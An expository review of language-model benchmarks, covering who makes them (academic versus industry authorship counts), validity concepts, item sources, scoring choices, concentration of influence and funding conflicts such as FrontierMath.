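# Who makes language-model benchmarks, and whether they reflect real-world use

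## What a benchmark is, and three questions about where it comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare language models. Each question or task in the set is an item. Someone runs several models on the same items, scores the answers and publishes a number for each model. Those numbers carry weight. Companies quote them when they release a model, researchers use them to judge whether a new method works, and the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

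Benchmarking is older than machine learning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the 1960s, when customers ran test programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, adapted it for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors got the same training data, worked on the same task and sent their entries to a referee for scoring. The tasks were narrow and had an obvious use, so a better score at transcribing speech meant, more or less, a better dictation machine. Today the same language model drafts letters, fixes software and explains diagnoses, so any set of test items covers only some of its uses.

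### How an ability becomes a score

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, shows the steps on a small scale. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2021 with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight basic calculations. In a typical problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to give the total. The correct answer is 48 + 24 = 72. The scoring program gives the model a point only if its final number is 72, a rule researchers call exact match.

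*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from academic conferences and broke each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The claim is whatever the makers or their readers conclude about a model from its score.

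Something can go wrong at each step. Word problems with one numerical answer leave out proof and estimation. They also test reading. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to interpreting the question, so a low score could reflect a failure of reading or of reasoning. Exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues saw models reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

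A benchmark can also stop being useful for comparing the best models as they improve. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K with ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the example problems. That is more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3, the largest model they used. In early 2025 *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* classed GSM8K as "saturated", meaning that leading models score so high that researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty labels and move on to harder benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors, but the later relabelling put the figure at about 5%.

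### Who made it, where the items came from, who reports it

When people call a benchmark "academic", they may mean either of two separate things, that university researchers made it or that its questions look like exam questions. A benchmark's origin is the kind of organisation whose people made it: academic, industry, non-profit, government or a mixture. Its item source is where its items came from, such as exams, code repositories, older benchmarks, hired experts or logs of users' requests. A public-source benchmark takes its items from material that anyone can obtain, whoever made the benchmark.

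MMLU, for years the standard test of general knowledge, fits the usual picture of a university benchmark. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Companies use public material too. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, all at OpenAI, built *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of machine-learning engineering, from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests.

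University researchers can also commission new questions. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), at the Universities of Pennsylvania and Washington, recruited people with formal training and at least three years' experience in their field. Each wrote five questions that had come up at work or that they wanted answered, which gave 2,177 questions in 32 fields. OpenAI, a company, also commissioned the problems in GSM8K, from freelancers on Upwork and workers for the data company Surge AI.

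| | Public items | Commissioned items |
|---|---|---|
| **Academic maker** | MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*: free practice exams and similar material | ExpertQA, from Malaviya and colleagues: questions from working professionals |
| **Industry maker** | MLE-bench, from Chan and colleagues: Kaggle competitions | GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues: word problems from hired writers |

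The categories in these cells are a little rough. GSM8K counts as "commissioned" because of how its items were created, but OpenAI later put all of them online. Its question writers also received sample questions generated by GPT-3, which they could adapt or use unchanged, so a language model contributed to the test from the start.

The source of a benchmark's questions matters in ways that the choice of maker does not. Kaggle's competitions came with public leaderboards, so Chan and colleagues could compare models with human contestants without extra work. Their best system reached at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. Public items also carry a higher risk of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Two benchmarks from the same company sit in different columns of the table, so we probably can't learn what the questions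 are like by counting makers.

Another question is who reports a benchmark. Model builders, the organisations that train and release models, decide which scores the public sees. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 releases by 11 builders in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one builder. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), appeared in just under half of the announcements.

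Builders also choose what to call a result. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it as one. Others listed it under "Reasoning", and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The use of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has moved even further from its original purpose. Its makers wanted material for experiments on how people can supervise a model whose answers they cannot easily check, but builders made it the second most popular benchmark of 2025.

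A model builder can keep an old academic test in use long after the test's makers have finished with it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU, a test from 2020, as a benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all released between December 2025 and February 2026.

Reporting also affects the evidence, because researchers who study benchmarks must choose which ones to include. Bean and colleagues drew theirs from conference proceedings and acknowledge that this can miss tests that company laboratories publish without peer review. Baack and colleagues included only benchmarks that builders advertise. The balance between university and company authors could easily differ between the two sets without either study being wrong.

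### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Three of its components matter most for comparing benchmarks with real use.

Content validity is the degree to which the items cover all important parts of the ability. Checking it requires an independent list of those parts to compare with the items. The list can be a syllabus for school mathematics or, for work, O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Bean and colleagues give an example of a gap in coverage. AIME candidates may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that can be worked out by hand. A benchmark made from AIME problems therefore won't test arithmetic with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

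Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles the setting in which people use the ability it measures. The obvious evidence is a usage log, a record of users' requests to a model and its replies. Researchers can use it to see whether real requests are as short, complete and self-contained as the test items. Some writers use the term more broadly, to mean whether findings carry over to natural situations. The narrower sense is more convenient here because whether findings carry over is largely a question of prediction.

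Predictive validity is how well a score predicts results outside the test. Researchers establish it by statistically comparing scores with a second set of results, either from another test or from a trial in which people do real work with the model. They cannot establish it by inspecting the test items alone.

A benchmark can have any one of these without the others. Few people need to ask a chatbot about Natalia's clips, but GSM8K scores might still predict which model gives better help with a household budget. A benchmark built from real user requests can still be a poor guide if its scoring rule rewards long answers and the users wanted short ones. Benchmark makers often leave these questions unanswered. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their test with a more realistic setting.

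### What "real-world use" can mean

Deployed use is what people and organisations do with a released model in the course of life or work. A benchmark could represent it in at least three ways: by the requests that people make most often, by the work that is worth most, or by the cases in which a mistake does most harm. Each amounts to a different set of weights on the same results. If *a*<sub>k</sub> is a model's success rate on requests of kind *k*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that kind, the overall score is

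*S* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1.

The choice of weights can change which model scores higher, as some invented figures show. Suppose model A succeeds at 95% of email rewrites, 60% of software repairs and 80% of questions about drug doses, and model B at 90%, 70% and 75%. If tasks are weighted by their share of requests, with rewrites at 80%, repairs at 15% and dose questions at 5%, A leads by 89 to 86. If they are weighted by economic value, with rewrites at 15%, repairs at 75% and dose questions at 10%, B leads by 74 to 67. If they are weighted by possible harm, dose questions make up most of the score and A leads again, though it still gets one dose in five wrong. An average may therefore be the wrong summary for dangerous cases. For this reason, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* separates the hardest tasks a model can do at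 all from the hardest it can do every time.

Every benchmark that reports a single average has such weights, whether or not anyone chose them. In MMLU, the weights must depend largely on how many practice questions the students could find for each subject.

The benchmarks in the table cover different kinds of use. MLE-bench covers skilled, well-paid work that few chatbot users attempt. ExpertQA comes closest to covering high-stakes use. When Malaviya and colleagues had experts check answers from 2023 systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, about 35% of the claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked full support from the sources they cited. Experts did not consider the source reliable for about half of the medical claims. These results are useful to a doctor deciding whether to rely on such a system, but they are weak evidence of what doctors usually type. The researchers could not get real query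 logs, so they turned to experts and instructed them to write difficult questions.

### The critiques of 2020 and 2021

Complaints that benchmarks neglect users predate ChatGPT. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applied the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared benchmark. A leaderboard rewards only a higher rank, but people who build products also care about a model's size, speed, energy use, fairness and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's example, two simple models reach 78% and 81% accuracy and a large one leads with 92%. A light model at about 85% might suit many users best, but it would not top the ranking, so the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it.

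They concede that researchers built cheaper models anyway. DistilBERT, a cut-down version of the language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of the original's language understanding. Their modest remedy was to publish the costs next to the scores and let each user reweight the ranking. The criticism would apply even to a benchmark with perfectly realistic items, since the items don't include cost or delay.

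*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) discusses systems that carry out a task on request, such as booking a table or searching a database. It lists five common ways that research on these systems departs from real use: synthetic language, artificial tasks, questions written by people who aren't the intended users, scripts that suggest wording to those people, and conversations that stop after one turn.

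Their best example is questions about photographs. The makers of the Visual Question Answering dataset mentioned helping visually impaired people as a use, but they collected their questions from sighted workers, whom they told to stump a "smart robot". VizWiz later gathered questions from blind people themselves. These questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Many had no answer because the photograph was blurred or showed the wrong thing. Models of the time struggled with them. de Vries and colleagues also explained why such data was scarce. Companies with assistants like Siri had logs of real use, but kept them private to protect their customers and because the logs were worth money.

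Raji and colleagues deny that success on benchmarks such as GLUE, which tests language understanding, amounts to general language understanding. They compare GLUE and ImageNet, which tests object recognition in pictures, to a museum in the children's book that gave their paper its title. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world, finds rooms such as "The Carrot Room", and at last opens a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. GLUE's makers started with 30 proposals, gathered by informally asking colleagues, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience".

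Benchmark makers can fix convenience sampling by defining the range of tasks first and then drawing from it. The stronger objection is that "general ability" has no such range, so better sampling would not help. A defender could reply that abilities tend to go together, so even a haphazard set of tasks may predict performance on other tasks. That is a claim about predictive validity, and it needs data. Raji and colleagues object only to treating these benchmarks as measures of general ability, and do not dispute that they are useful.

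Criticism has grown since, with little effect on the habit. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly addressed the shortcomings of benchmarks, and more than half dated from 2023 or later. Baack and colleagues found that two of the tests builders advertised most in 2025, MMLU-Pro and the picture-based MMMU, are presented by their makers as measures of progress towards "Expert AGI". This means a system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The makers took the term from a framework that does not specify who counts as a skilled adult or how many tasks would be enough.

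## Counts of academic and industry authorship

In one recent count of benchmark papers at academic conferences, all-academic teams outnumber all-company teams by seven to one. Company authors outnumber academic ones in another recent count, which covers the benchmarks that model builders advertised in 2025. Both counts are probably about right, because they cover different benchmarks and one counts teams while the other counts authors.

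### Benchmarks in conference papers

For their November 2025 review, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from three machine-learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded articles that did not introduce a new benchmark or whose benchmark needed audio or video, which left 522. Finally, 29 human reviewers went through these and kept 445. To check the model's screening, the researchers sorted 50 articles by hand and found that it had wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

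The reviewers also recorded who wrote each paper:

| Authorship | Entries | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 230 | 51% |
| Mixed academia and industry | 186 | 41% |
| Industry | 33 | 7% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

These entries add up to 453, eight more than the number of papers. Bean and colleagues do not explain the difference. Several other questions in their codebook have a similar surplus, so perhaps some papers have more than one entry.

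Academics helped to write at least 92% of these benchmarks, and company staff helped to write 48%. The mixed group ranges from company papers with a couple of university advisers to university papers with a couple of company co-authors.

Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on how to code authorship in only 73% of cases, even though affiliations are printed under a paper's title. They may have differed over how to treat research institutes or how many company authors make a paper "mixed".

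A larger gap is in company benchmarks, because a search of conference proceedings misses those published elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, introduced SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, in a blog post.

### Benchmarks that model builders advertise

Baack and colleagues, whose study appeared in May 2026, looked up the affiliations of the people who made the benchmarks used in 2025 model release announcements. The study covered 139 releases from 11 model builders, and 112 of those releases included at least one benchmark result. Four of the builders are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and the other seven are American or European.

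The table gives the percentage of benchmark authors in each kind of organisation. "Western" and "Chinese" refer to the builders that advertised the benchmarks, wherever the authors worked.

| Benchmarks advertised by | Published | Industry | Academia | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All builders | Any year | 43.9 | 39.0 | 10.1 |
| All builders | 2025 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 6.8 |
| Western builders | Any year | 52.3 | 38.2 | 9.1 |
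| Western builders | 2025 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 7.4 |
| Chinese builders | Any year | 42.6 | 42.8 | 14.7 |
| Chinese builders | 2025 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 8.3 |

The regional rows are not directly comparable with the first two because the overall figures include independent authors and authors of unspecified affiliation, while the regional figures leave them out. These authors make up 6.4% of the total and 10.9% for 2025. Without them, the industry share for all builders would be about 47% for any year and 55% for 2025. Even so, nearly two-thirds of authors on the new benchmarks that Western builders advertised worked in industry, compared with fewer than half for Chinese builders.

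These percentages give an author the same weight whether their benchmark appeared in one announcement or dozens, so they don't measure how much attention each group's benchmarks receive. Some popular tests also hardly have "benchmark authors". The people who wrote the AIME 2025 problems, for instance, did not set out to test language models.

### Paper counts and author counts

Measures of academic authorship depend on whether one counts authors or papers. Suppose six academics and four company employees write one benchmark paper, and 90 company employees write another. Academics make up 6% of all authors but are the majority on one of the two papers.

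| Counting rule | Academic share |
|---|---|
| Assign each paper to the majority of its authors | 50% |
| Work out the academic share of each paper, then average | 30% |
| Count every author once | 6% |
| Treat any paper with a company author as industry | 0% |

Under the majority rule, the two papers split evenly between academia and industry, although only six of their 100 authors are academics. Baack and colleagues counted individual authors, while Bean and colleagues classified whole papers and would have classed one of these two as mixed and the other as industry.

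In symbols, if paper *p* has *n*<sub>p</sub> authors and a fraction *s*<sub>p</sub> of them are academics, the academic share of all authors is

Σ *n*<sub>p</sub>*s*<sub>p</sub> / Σ *n*<sub>p</sub>.

These percentages weight each paper by its number of authors, so a few very large teams can dominate them. Baack and colleagues' figures imply roughly 2,400 authors in total. Humanity's Last Exam alone, a set of very hard academic questions published in 2025, credits hundreds of contributors. How Baack and colleagues classified those contributors could noticeably shift the percentages.

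Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, applied the strictest rule, under which one company author makes a paper an industry paper. They reasoned that even one such author probably gives the team access to the company's resources. In their random sample of 100 papers from the 2022 EMNLP conference, 27 introduced a new dataset. By their rule, industry produced 16 of these, academia ten and a non-profit one. Under the same rule, Bean and colleagues would have classed 48% of their entries as industry and 51% as academic. Academia's apparent dominance therefore depends a good deal on how papers with both academic and company authors are classified. But when Aitken and colleagues repeated their main analysis with a majority rule, the results barely changed.

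A rough calculation suggests that the choice of unit does not explain the whole disagreement. If every team in the conference review was the same size and mixed teams were half academic and half industry, academics would make up about 71% of the authors and company staff about 28%. To reach the ratio of company to academic authors that Baack and colleagues found, all-company papers would need, on average, about eight times as many authors as the other papers. Some company papers do have very long author lists, but an eightfold difference seems too large. Most likely, the two studies also differ because companies advertise a different set of benchmarks from the one that conferences publish.

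Aitken and colleagues found a similar pattern in the datasets, pretrained models and earlier best results that their 100 papers relied on. Most of these resources published in 2022 came from industry. Yet in a count they cite by Abdalla and others, industry produced only 13.3% of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since 44% of the EMNLP papers in the team's own sample counted as industry under its rule. Even so, industry's work seems to be used more than its share of publications suggests.

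The makers and users of a benchmark can come from different organizations, as in software repair. University researchers created SWE-bench from 2,294 real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI later had people check a selection of these problems, which became the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. Anyone can submit a system to the public leaderboards. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, studied who does by classifying all 212 entries on two of the leaderboards up to September 2025.

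Companies made 106 of these entries and academic teams made 67. The company entries came from 45 submitters and the academic ones from only eight, so industry's share is much larger if one counts organisations. The best company system solved 76.8% of the Verified tasks, compared with 67.6% for the best academic one. Although SWE-bench originated in academia, it has become largely a contest between companies.

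### Whether the industry share is rising

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in release announcements increasingly come from industry. Their main evidence is that industry's share of authors is 43.9% for all the benchmarks and 49.3% for those published in 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend, because all the announcements date from one year and the researchers themselves warn against using the data to study trends or compare publication years.

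Old and new benchmarks in 2025 announcements are hard to compare because the old ones had years to become standards, while the new ones had to attract a model builder's attention within months. That is easier if the builder made the benchmark.

Suppose companies and universities each publish 20 good benchmarks every year. Builders start using the company benchmarks immediately, but they pick up only five of the academic ones in the first year and the other 15 in the second. A survey of the benchmarks used in 2025 announcements would find that companies made 20 of the 25 from 2025, or 80%, but only 20 of the 40 from 2024, or 50%. Industry's share would appear to be growing even though nothing is changing, and the same survey in any other year would give the same result.

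Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a model builder had at least partly created and then used on its own models. Of these, 19 (52.8%) dated from 2025, out of roughly 65 benchmarks published that year. The other 17 were among roughly 166 older benchmarks. The researchers see a growing trend, but the difference may be partly due to timing, because a company can include its own benchmark in an announcement the day it publishes it, while a university has to wait for a company to notice its work.

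Baack and colleagues describe SWE-bench Verified as the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025, but Martinez and Franch give its release date as 13 August 2024. Moving it to 2024 would remove some OpenAI authors from the 2025 group. This would probably change the percentages only slightly, but it would reduce the apparent rise.

A rise is still plausible, because industry's share of all language-processing research has grown. Aitken and colleagues cite a 180% increase in industry's presence in the ACL Anthology between 2017 and 2022. In their EMNLP sample, 44% of papers had an industry affiliation, up from 24% in 2019–2021. These figures cover all kinds of papers, only some of which introduce benchmarks.

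Two fairly simple studies would settle the matter. One would repeat the survey of announcements for 2023 and 2024 and compare benchmarks of the same age. The other would break down by year the authorship data from the conference review, since Bean and colleagues have already coded papers from 2018 to 2024.

### What model builders select

Builders agree on few of the benchmarks they advertise, whoever made the benchmarks. Of the total, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one builder, and 89 of those appeared in just one model release. The single-builder share is slightly higher among Western builders (70.3%) than among Chinese ones (64.7%). A customer comparing two companies' models will often find that each has published results the other lacks.

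Shared benchmarks don't completely solve this problem, because builders also disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Some builders list LiveCodeBench, a programming test, under "Reasoning", while Alibaba's announcements have listed it under instruction-following, "post-training" and "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies across all the benchmarks they examined. A reader who looks only at the headings could think two companies had tested different abilities when they had run the same test.

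Criticism does not seem to stop model builders from citing a benchmark either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of this benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after that estimate. Some of these releases may already have been in preparation, but the benchmark clearly remained in use.

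Mathematics is especially prominent, appearing in ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks, either as the whole subject or as part of a wider exam. Tests of longer tasks are becoming more common, and all 12 of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classed as "strategic planning" were new in 2025. They found no benchmark that tested for bias, harm or resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. However, the study left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, where companies usually report such results. The study therefore shows which tests companies choose to promote, and they may well run many others.

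If a company runs 50 benchmarks and advertises only the ten on which its model did best, the overall picture can be too favourable even if every score is accurate. Nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens, because the company's announcements do not list the tests it ran but left out.

### How concentrated the influence is

The division between academia and industry also shows little about how many institutions matter. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) tried to measure this in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*. Of the 248 benchmarks in a registry kept by Evidently AI, a company that makes evaluation software, they found 134 with a public paper, code and data under an open licence.

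They gave each benchmark *b* a weight based on its number of citations, *c*<sub>b</sub>, and its number of stars, *s*<sub>b</sub>, on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users award stars to projects they like:

*a*<sub>b</sub> = log(1 + *c*<sub>b</sub>) + 0.25 log(1 + *s*<sub>b</sub>)

They then divided this weight equally among the *n*<sub>b</sub> institutions to which the benchmark's authors belonged. The "authority" of institution *i* is the sum of its portions:

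*A*<sub>i</sub> = Σ *a*<sub>b</sub> / *n*<sub>b</sub>

Logarithms greatly reduce the advantage of famous benchmarks. A benchmark with 999 citations and 9,999 stars gets a weight of log(1,000) + 0.25 log(10,000), which equals log(10,000). Two benchmarks with 99 citations each and no stars have the same combined weight, 2 log(100). An institution can therefore gain as much authority from two modest benchmarks as from one widely used one. Equal division is also crude, because a university that wrote the entire test gets the same credit as a partner that checked a few answers.

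By this measure, the leading institution out of 424 held about 31% of all authority, and the top three held about 49%. Cebrian and colleagues report a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of 0.89. It would be 0 if every institution had the same authority and close to 1 if one institution had all of it. Model building was less concentrated, with the most prolific developer in their data accounting for about 17% of models.

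However, these numbers are inconsistent. The paper also gives a Gini coefficient of 0.889 for a chart of benchmarks by country, and its table of robustness checks starts from a coefficient of 0.675. It reports a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares, of about 0.042, but one institution with a 31% share would alone bring the index to at least 0.096. Influence over benchmarks is probably quite concentrated, but 0.89 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

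The affiliations are another weak point. Cebrian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to name each author's main institution in the year of publication, instead of copying it from the paper. A model can do this well for a famous professor, but it may have to guess for an obscure contributor, and it could easily guess a well-known institution.

Wrong affiliations may have inflated Google's position in the network that Cebrian and colleagues built from benchmarks, authors and institutions. The best-connected benchmark in the network, with about 450 links, is BIG-bench, a huge collection of tasks that Google led and many outsiders contributed to. Google is the best-connected institution, with about 420 links. If the model assigned many of the outside contributors to Google, it would have made Google look far more central than it is. The researchers acknowledge that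 wrong affiliations could meaningfully change their concentration figures.

The researchers found no clear change in concentration over time. They also built a simulation in which newcomers either publish a new benchmark or choose an existing one, with a strong preference for popular ones. A steady supply of new benchmarks reduced concentration, while penalties for overusing old ones made little difference. This result depends on how strongly the simulated newcomers prefer popular benchmarks, which the researchers set themselves.

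Less concentration is not always better. Cebrian and colleagues point out that a few dominant benchmarks give everyone a common basis for comparison. The 2025 announcements show the opposite problem, with many benchmarks but few that several builders share.

### What affiliation changes

The most obvious reason to care about authorship is conflict of interest. A company that writes a benchmark and tests its own model on it can choose tasks that suit the model, and it knows the answers. OpenAI advertised results on ten of its own benchmarks. Companies can also gain an advantage on other people's benchmarks, for example by privately testing several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

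Company benchmarks do not always flatter the company's models. On OpenAI's MLE-bench, even the best system in the original paper won no medal in most of the competitions. A hard test can suit a company, because it leaves room for the next model to improve. Academics need publications and citations, and a benchmark made from free exam questions is a quick way to get both, so they have a reason to choose convenient questions even if they do not care which company's model wins.

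Industry teams may also be less open. Aitken and colleagues found that 94% of the academic papers in their sample came with public code or data, compared with 75% of the industry papers. The sample was small and covered all kinds of research. Openness matters for benchmarks because outsiders cannot check questions that are kept private, although keeping them private also helps prevent contamination.

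An author's affiliation does not show who paid for the work, so Aitken and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound on industry's presence. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is the best-known example of industry funding that affiliations did not show. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, presented it in November 2024 as a joint effort with dozens of mathematicians. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark.

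OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding some problems back to check scores independently. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Still, some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying, and readers of the first results could not take OpenAI's involvement into account. A count of affiliations would record FrontierMath as the work of a non-profit and several universities.

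The studies of benchmarks have similar ties. A researcher on the conference review disclosed a grant from Meta and funding from Sony. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, partly funded the study by Cebrian and colleagues, which ranked Google first among institutions. They state that their funders had no role in the study. One of the three researchers who surveyed the 2025 announcements used to work for Google DeepMind. An affiliation count would miss all of these ties, which the three groups disclosed. Nothing suggests that the ties distorted the results.

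"Industry" is also too broad a category, because it combines companies with different interests. An affiliation count would group OpenAI with Scale AI, which sells training data to model builders and produced Humanity's Last Exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. A data vendor has no obvious reason to want one builder's model to beat another's, but it could profit from a benchmark that exposes a weakness, since builders may then buy data to fix it. This need not be dishonest, and the weakness may be real, but the vendor still has a reason to favour testing abilities that its own data can improve.

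University researchers have a different problem. They usually can't see what people do with deployed models. ExpertQA found that companies keep most usage logs private. Academic benchmarks may rely on exams and other public material partly because their makers have little else to work with. If so, giving universities access to usage data could do more to make benchmarks realistic than changing who writes them.

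One of the better arguments for involving companies is that they know what their customers ask for and where their products fail, and can afford to pay specialists. Aitken and colleagues suggest that the high cost of collecting and labelling data helps explain why industry produced more of the new datasets in their sample. For SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI paid people to review tasks from the university-made SWE-bench and remove those that were unsolvable or unreasonably hard.

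Keeping companies out would therefore have serious drawbacks, and would probably make benchmarks less realistic. A better safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the result hold some of the questions and run the tests. Makers should also say who paid for the benchmark, who has seen the answers and whether anyone involved sells related training data. These facts are more informative than an employer's name and take almost no effort to publish.

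### Authorship and realism

Bean and colleagues coded every paper for authorship and realism and put the full dataset online. But they have not published a table that combines the two, so their review does not show whether academic benchmarks are less realistic than industry ones.

Academic benchmarks vary widely in how realistic their tasks are. Academic teams made both SWT-Bench, in which a model writes software tests for real bug reports, and a set of negotiation games between language models. The reviewers classed the first as a complete real-world task and the second as a constructed one.

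Anyone can build the missing table from the dataset, but it would need careful interpretation. The two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed on how realistic a task was only 32% of the time, the lowest figure for any question in the codebook. Such random disagreement tends to hide real differences between groups. The industry group is also small. If three of its 33 papers used complete real-world tasks, the observed rate would be 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 24%. That interval includes rates close to zero and rates far above the average for the whole review, which is below 10%.

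## Audits of where test questions come from

Only 33.6% of the conference benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took all their items from one kind of source, so the shares in this table overlap.

| Item source | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Written by hand for the benchmark | 43.3% |
| Existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other existing material | 38.2% |
| Generated by a language model | 31.2% |

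Benchmark makers wrote new questions about as often as they took them from older benchmarks, so the picture of benchmarks as recycled exam papers is only partly right. Benchmarks with a single source most often drew on another benchmark. Such borrowing can hide a question's original source. MMLU's questions, for example, come from free practice exams, but a reviewer could reasonably classify a benchmark that reuses them as drawing on existing benchmarks.

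Makers also have to choose items from their source. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning that the makers used a dataset because it was easy to get. Another 27.0% did this for part of their sample. More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which makers set out the range of tasks they want to cover and pick items to fill it. Only 17.1% drew items at random from a defined range, although this method best supports claims about the whole range. Even careful sampling covers only the range the makers define, so a benchmark drawn from exam questions omits any task that exams don't include.

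Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a person's request. About a third (32.3%) used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people that the model carries out on a mock website. Tasks that only represent real ones, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. The largest group, 40.7%, used constructed tasks, and 28.5% used nothing else. In one of these, the model reads an invented conversation and answers questions about what each speaker believes.

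The review's codebook shows that benchmark makers rarely compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, for example by comparing scores on a medical exam with results from supporting doctors in practice. Reviewers answered "yes" to whether the makers had made such a comparison for 23 benchmarks and "no" for 308. For another 119, they answered that the benchmark was itself realistic. The review's published figure of 31.2% combines the 23 with the 119.

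So only about 5% of the benchmarks came with a comparison. For the other 26%, a reviewer judged that the test was already realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, so the reviewers presumably accepted many partly real tasks as realistic enough.

### How public material becomes a test

Public material can come from real use. For example, people wrote the bug reports in SWE-bench because their software had failed. But benchmark makers gradually distort the material as they turn it into items that a program can score.

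Where test questions come from depends first on what material is available. Exams, contests and open-source code are easy to find and often free to reuse, while the owners of hospital notes, office emails and half-finished spreadsheets have good reasons to keep them private. Benchmark makers who start with what is online therefore exclude most office work.

Makers then tend to drop questions that a program can't mark. The project behind *MathArena* (2025) tests models on recent mathematics competitions, including HMMT, a contest for secondary-school students. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains that MathArena left out problems from the February 2026 contest that called for a proof or a construction. The 33 remaining problems each have one final answer. The preference for answers a program can mark is widespread. In the conference review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact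 matching for at least some of their scoring and 40.7% used only that, while 13.0% used any human ratings.

A self-contained question also leaves out the situation around it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) compares licensing-exam questions with hospital work. An exam question includes all the facts needed to answer it, but a doctor starts with much less and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A model can therefore do well on the exam without showing that it would notice a missing fact.

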